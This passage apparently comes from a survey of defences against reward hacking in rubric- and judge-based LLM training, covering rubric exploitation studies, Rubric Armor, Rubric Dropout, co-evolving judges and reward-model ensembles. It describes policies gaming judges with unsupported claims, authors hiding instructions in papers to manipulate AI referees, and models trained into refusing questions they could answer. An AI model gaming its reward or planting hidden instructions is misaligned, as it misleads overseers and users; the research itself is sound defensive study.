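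Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and makes a claim the evidence doesn't allow. Another LLM checks for such claims using a prepared list of permitted and forbidden ones. On 150 tasks, the attacker exploited 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 LLMs wrote them. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics for them had failed, the range was 36% to 98%.

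Rubrics written directly from the lists of permitted and forbidden claims were not exploited on any of the 45 hard tasks. A rubric can therefore reward honesty on these tasks, although the result is partly built in because the checker used the same lists. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging was exploited 64% of the time. Seven of the 11 LLMs did no better with rubrics tailored to each task. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which unsupported claim will earn points.

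When the LLMs were told to write rubrics that reward faithful use of evidence, exploitation on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for one model, from 42% to 36% for another and from 67% to 49% for a third. Only the last drop was clearly larger than chance would explain.

The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on the checker. With the same 45 rubrics and the same attacks, the exploitation rate was 33.3%, 66.7% or 75.6%, depending on which of three checkers was used. The attacker was also instructed to exploit the rubric. In a small test without an attacker, an ordinary model wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks, and the rubric was used to pick the best. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the chosen answer was always honest. But five answers put little pressure on a rubric, and a training run would search much harder.

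Developers can also use attacks to improve a rubric. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one LLM writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that the answer fails the task, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. The cycle repeats up to seven times. For example, a rubric for a question about France's capital might check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks. The revised rubric would check for that error too.

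Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Accuracy was 70.1% with rubrics that an LLM wrote in one attempt, 74.0% with the best competing method, and 77.1% with the repaired rubrics. The repairs worked best when the attacker wrote deliberately bad answers that met the rubric. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing answers, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but weren't deliberately bad.

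The researchers trained three small models with the different rubrics, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. These included every measure that corrected for length or style, which suggests that the gains didn't come simply from longer or more heavily formatted answers. But GPT-4.1 judged all of these tests, including Arena-Hard, where Liu and colleagues' policies had misled the same judge. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much mistaken credit the policies earned during training, so their evidence about reward hacking is indirect. The method also relies on an LLM to recognise a bad answer, so it can't repair a fault that the LLM overlooks.

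Other methods protect the verifier or change the rubric during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes checks that a program can run and shows the LLM only the context it needs for each remaining criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric each round.

### Whether longer rubrics close gaps

Adding criteria seems an obvious remedy if a policy can exploit whatever a rubric omits. Mei, Gu and colleagues (*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained models with rubrics of four sizes and tested them on expert reasoning and on research tasks, which require searching for information.

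| Criteria in the rubric | Research tasks | Expert reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

On research tasks, where covering many points is part of doing well, the longest rubrics gave the best results, though the second-shortest rubrics, not the shortest, gave the worst. On expert reasoning, the shortest rubrics gave the best results. These scores measure how well the models performed, not how much they gamed the reward, so they can't show whether the extra criteria removed ways to game it or added new ones.

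The other studies suggest that a rubric's length matters less than what its criteria reward. Yang and colleagues' repairs raised the average number of criteria only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one set of questions, so most of the improvement came from better criteria. Among the rubrics written by one LLM in Qin and colleagues' test, the nine shortest were exploited more often than average, so keeping a rubric short does not by itself prevent exploitation.

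In the fever example, adding 2 points for mentioning room temperature would give the policy another easy way to make up for leaving out the urgent advice. Subtracting 2 points for recommending an ice bath would penalise only that error. A criterion that the answer must contain no false medical claims would cover ice baths and every other false claim, but the verifier would have to judge the whole answer, much as a judge without a rubric does. Criteria about correctness made up only 3.6% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics. Giving them more weight would penalise false claims more heavily, but it would also increase the policy's incentive to make errors that the verifier can't recognise.

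## Secrecy, randomness and updating the evaluator

Most of the policies in these experiments faced a judge or rubric that never changed, so they had hundreds of rounds to find what it overlooked. An evaluator can make this harder by hiding its rule, making it partly random, or revising it as people adapt.

Holistic evaluators are often hard to predict. An applicant can count the keywords in a job advertisement but can only guess how a recruiter will judge a whole application. If applicants game the recruiter less, the reason could be that the recruiter uses more information or that applicants can't predict the recruiter's judgment. These effects are separate, since a bank can hide a formula with three signals or publish one with fifty. In Kenya, the standard three-signal rule was more accurate when it was secret, so secrecy helped without any added signals.

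### When hiding the rule backfires

The Kenyan participants knew almost nothing about the secret rule, but people often know something about past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who act on that knowledge. They arrive one at a time, and each can change their features only to certain alternatives. They can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, in which each rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one that replaced it. Students do something similar when they aim for a university's published cut-offs from past years.

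Suppose a college used to reward long lists of activities but now treats them as padding. An applicant with three activities would get in under the new rule. She knows only the old rule, so she adds seven more, and the college turns her down. If the college had published the change, she would not have added them.

Hiding the rule can also make it harder for the evaluator to learn from mistakes. In the standard model, people who can see the rule and can't meet it change nothing, so the evaluator sees them as they are. People who have to guess the rule may change something even when it can't help them. If $k$ different sets of features can all end up looking the same, the evaluator doesn't know which of them a person started with. Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by up to roughly $k/(1-\gamma)$, and that each of the two factors, $k$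 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, is unavoidable in some cases. The second factor comes from people's memory of old rules and equals 10 when $\gamma=0.9$.

These results are for the worst-case sequence of people, so they don't show how often secrecy backfires in practice. Together with the Kenyan results, they suggest that secrecy helps when people have little information and does most harm when they act on a rule that has since changed. Secrecy offers little protection against a policy in training, which can learn what earns a reward from its scores without seeing the judge's instructions.

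Secrecy also harms the people being scored. It keeps rejected borrowers from finding out what to improve, and it favors anyone who has a well-informed friend or the means to test the rule, like the Kenyan fraudster with 30 SIM cards.

### Adding chance to the decision

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) uses a theoretical example with two types of people to show how a published rule can discourage gaming if its outcome is partly random. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are qualified, and the others can make themselves look qualified at a cost of half what acceptance is worth. If the evaluator accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified applicants fake it, and the evaluator is right about only 50 people.

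Now suppose the evaluator announces that it will accept everyone who looks qualified and toss a coin for everyone else. Faking raises an unqualified applicant's chance from 50% to 100%, which is not enough to make faking worthwhile, so nobody fakes. The evaluator accepts all 50 qualified applicants and rejects about 25 of the others, making about 75 correct decisions.

More generally, nobody has a reason to fake if the chance of acceptance never rises by more than the cost of faking:

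$$f(x')-f(x)\le c(x,x').$$

Here $f(x)$ is the chance of acceptance with features $x$, and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of changing them to $x'$, as a fraction of the value of acceptance. Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about costs, some rule of this kind is best for an evaluator that wants both accuracy and low gaming costs for qualified people. When faking costs less, the chance of acceptance must rise more slowly as features improve, which makes the rule less accurate.

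If accuracy is the only goal, an evaluator may not need randomness. The school in Hardt and colleagues' example needed only a higher cut-off. Randomness helps when the evaluator can't raise the cut-off far enough, for example because the test has a maximum mark.

The evaluator also has to stick to the coin toss. Once nobody fakes, it can see who is qualified and has a reason to skip the toss, but applicants who expect this will start faking again. A noisy test avoids this problem. Suppose qualified applicants always look qualified on the test, and unqualified applicants who don't fake have a 50% chance of looking qualified. About 75 people then look qualified, and 50 of them are, so the evaluator does best by accepting all 75. Faking gains an applicant no more than before, and the evaluator has no reason to change its rule.

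The drawback of adding noise is that people with identical qualifications get different results, which the law may not allow, as Braverman and Garg note. Chance is also a poor explanation to give someone for a rejection. But noise can make treatment fairer between groups. In one of their models, two equally qualified groups differ somewhat in how easily they can fake, and the most accurate single cut-off judges the smaller group less accurately, whichever group finds faking easier. With enough noise, nobody in either group fakes, and the evaluator is equally accurate for both and, in some cases, more accurate overall.

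Checks that sometimes miss gaming can also add randomness. Gans (2025), in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, models authors who can hide instructions in their papers and referees who can leave the reviewing to an AI. If AI reviews take little effort but are poor, referees may delegate everything, and the market for reviewed papers collapses. A moderate chance of detection can prevent this, because only authors with weak papers then risk hiding instructions.

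Suppose half of all papers are weak, every weak paper contains hidden instructions, and a check catches half of them. Every paper it catches is weak, and a paper that passes has a two-thirds chance of being good, up from one half. A perfect check would deter everyone from hiding instructions, so it would reveal nothing about quality. In Gans's model, the information from imperfect detection leads referees to do some of the reviews themselves. Once AI reviews are reasonably accurate, this benefit disappears and strong detection is best. Even where moderate detection helps, some dishonest authors escape it, which is unfair to the honest ones.

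### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria in each round of training, always keeping at least three. It scores all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, graded the model's answers to separate questions.

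| Subject | Criteria left out | Best reference score | Average reference score, rounds 400–600 | Criteria credited by the training judge but not the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
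| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by round 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points when half the criteria were left out. The peak scores were similar, so dropout would mainly help developers who can't tell when to stop training. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria lowered the average score to 27.7, perhaps because the rest no longer covered everything that mattered. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs.

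Unlike the coin toss, which reduced the average gain from faking, dropout leaves the relative value of each criterion unchanged on average. It mainly makes rewards noisier for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion, while an answer that is better on most criteria tends to win whichever ones remain. *Rubric Dropout* offers this explanation as an intuition, which its experiments don't establish.

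Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If two criteria measure the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of dropping out, both drop out only 25% of the time. Grouping them so that they drop out together raises this to 50%. This grouping improved the average reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes.

Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge, and grouping the criteria takes only one pass before training. Using dropout to assess job applicants would be hard to defend, because it would ignore some people's main strength at random. That objection doesn't apply to a policy being trained, which isn't owed fair treatment in any particular round.

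### Judges and rubrics that change during training

A developer can also keep training the judge, so that a trick stops earning reward once the policy overuses it. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) used such a judge as its only source of reward. As the policy's answers changed, the judge kept training to tell them from a collection of good answers. The policy's reward for each answer was the probability the judge assigned to it coming from the collection.

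If an answer has probability $p$ in the collection and $\pi$ under the policy, and the judge sees equally many answers from each, its best estimate of the probability that the answer came from the collection is $p/(p+\pi)$. A trick that makes up one in 1,000 answers from each source gets a reward of 0.5. If it spreads to a tenth of the policy's answers, its reward falls to about 0.01, whereas a fixed judge would keep giving it the same reward.

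Bou and colleagues tested this on three tasks where a program could check the answers, but they used the program only to measure the results. The table compares the policies they trained this way with policies trained directly on rewards from the program.

| Task | Rewarded by the program | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
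| Combining given numbers to reach a target | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Converting molecular notation to formulas | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

The policies trained with a judge had more training, so the small advantages in the first two rows may not mean much. In the chemistry task, training the model to imitate the collected answers worked better than any of these methods, at 94.5%.

Another test compared a judge that trained alongside the policy with a fixed one. The collection contained only biomedical abstracts, but the policy's instructions didn't mention the subject. With the fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the 128 final abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With the updated judge, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and they remained varied. The judges were different models and gave rewards in different ways, so updating may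 not explain the whole difference.

This method produces good answers only if the collected answers are good and any answer that resembles them is also good. That is true of multiplication, where only one answer is right, but not of grant proposals. Bou and colleagues also trained a policy to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants from their titles. When biomedical experts saw a real and a generated abstract side by side, they mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time. Some of the later abstracts supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings, which the policy must have made up because it had only a title. Real abstracts cite such findings too, so the judge was unlikely to penalise the invented ones.

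The judge must also be able to detect the differences that remain. On the number task, smaller judges stopped helping or made the policy worse. The judge must also still detect old tricks, much as a credit score does better when its retraining includes the old data. For the grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues therefore mixed the policy's earlier answers into the judge's training.

If the judge improves too quickly, it gives almost no reward to any of the policy's answers, so the policy can't learn which are better. The researchers therefore skipped some of the judge's updates when it became too accurate. Even so, the policy's success with the grant abstracts rose and fell during training. The method also needed a lot of computing power, since the judge had 235 billion parameters and the policy 32 billion.

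Other researchers revise the rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric writer alongside the policy, because a fixed rubric may stop distinguishing good answers from bad ones as the policy improves. *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts criteria to the policy's answers and tries to stop judges from crediting empty assurances in place of the required content. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes DR Tulu, a system that keeps adding rules against reward hacks detected during training. As with search engine updates, each rule is added only after the hack has begun to work.

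Revised rubrics also need evidence of quality from outside the process. A rubric writer rewarded only for separating the policy's answers could settle on differences that don't matter. One method described in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses preference labels to update its rubric writer and judge, which could provide such evidence. In another method from the paper, the same model writes both the answers and the rubrics, so it may well overlook the same faults in both. Changing the rubric also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, and two equally good human applicants could get different decisions a month apart.

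### Several judges at once

Combining judges can protect against tricks that fool only one of them. Research from 2023 showed both the promise of this and its limits. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They compared the average score, the lowest score, and an average with a penalty for disagreement:

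$$R=\operatorname{mean}(R_i)-\lambda\operatorname{Var}(R_i).$$

Choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers with a single reward model led to a decline in quality. Using the lowest score from several reward models, or penalizing disagreement among them, prevented this decline. Averaging their scores did not prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a KL penalty, but only a twentieth as strong as a single reward model needed.

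That experiment used a larger model in place of human raters. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences for two of its three tasks and found that combined reward models beat single ones but could still share errors. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and policies rewarded for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Combinations worked better when the models had differed from the start of their training on general text than when they differed only in the later training on preferences.

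A formula shows why shared errors survive. If $J$ judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimate that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by all the judges.

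They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge accepts the same invented policy as grounds for refusing a request, their scores agree just as they would for a good answer. A penalty for disagreement therefore has no effect on such an error.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how an error shared by several judges can affect training. Two small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. The judges were strict and tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about these capitals. When tested after training on questions they had not trained on, one model refused to name 85% of the former capitals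 it had known, and the other refused to name 95%.

The models could still produce the right answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", models trained with single judges gave the right capital in at least 90% of the cases they had refused. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem. By contrast, when a judge rewarded a wrong answer to one question, the effect hardly spread to other questions. Shared errors may therefore matter most when they concern a whole kind of answer.

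Yue and Vance also tried using no judge. They rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training, and for saying "I don't know" when too few agreed. On average, this worked about as well as rewarding it with an answer key, and the models declined to answer only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals they knew. It worked less well for a model that was often confidently wrong. Voting also suits short factual answers better than essays.

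Running five judges takes roughly five times as much compute as running one of the same size. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, in which reward models share most of their network or developers average several models' parameters into one. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that models with more in common also share more errors, so these designs may offer less protection than separate judges.
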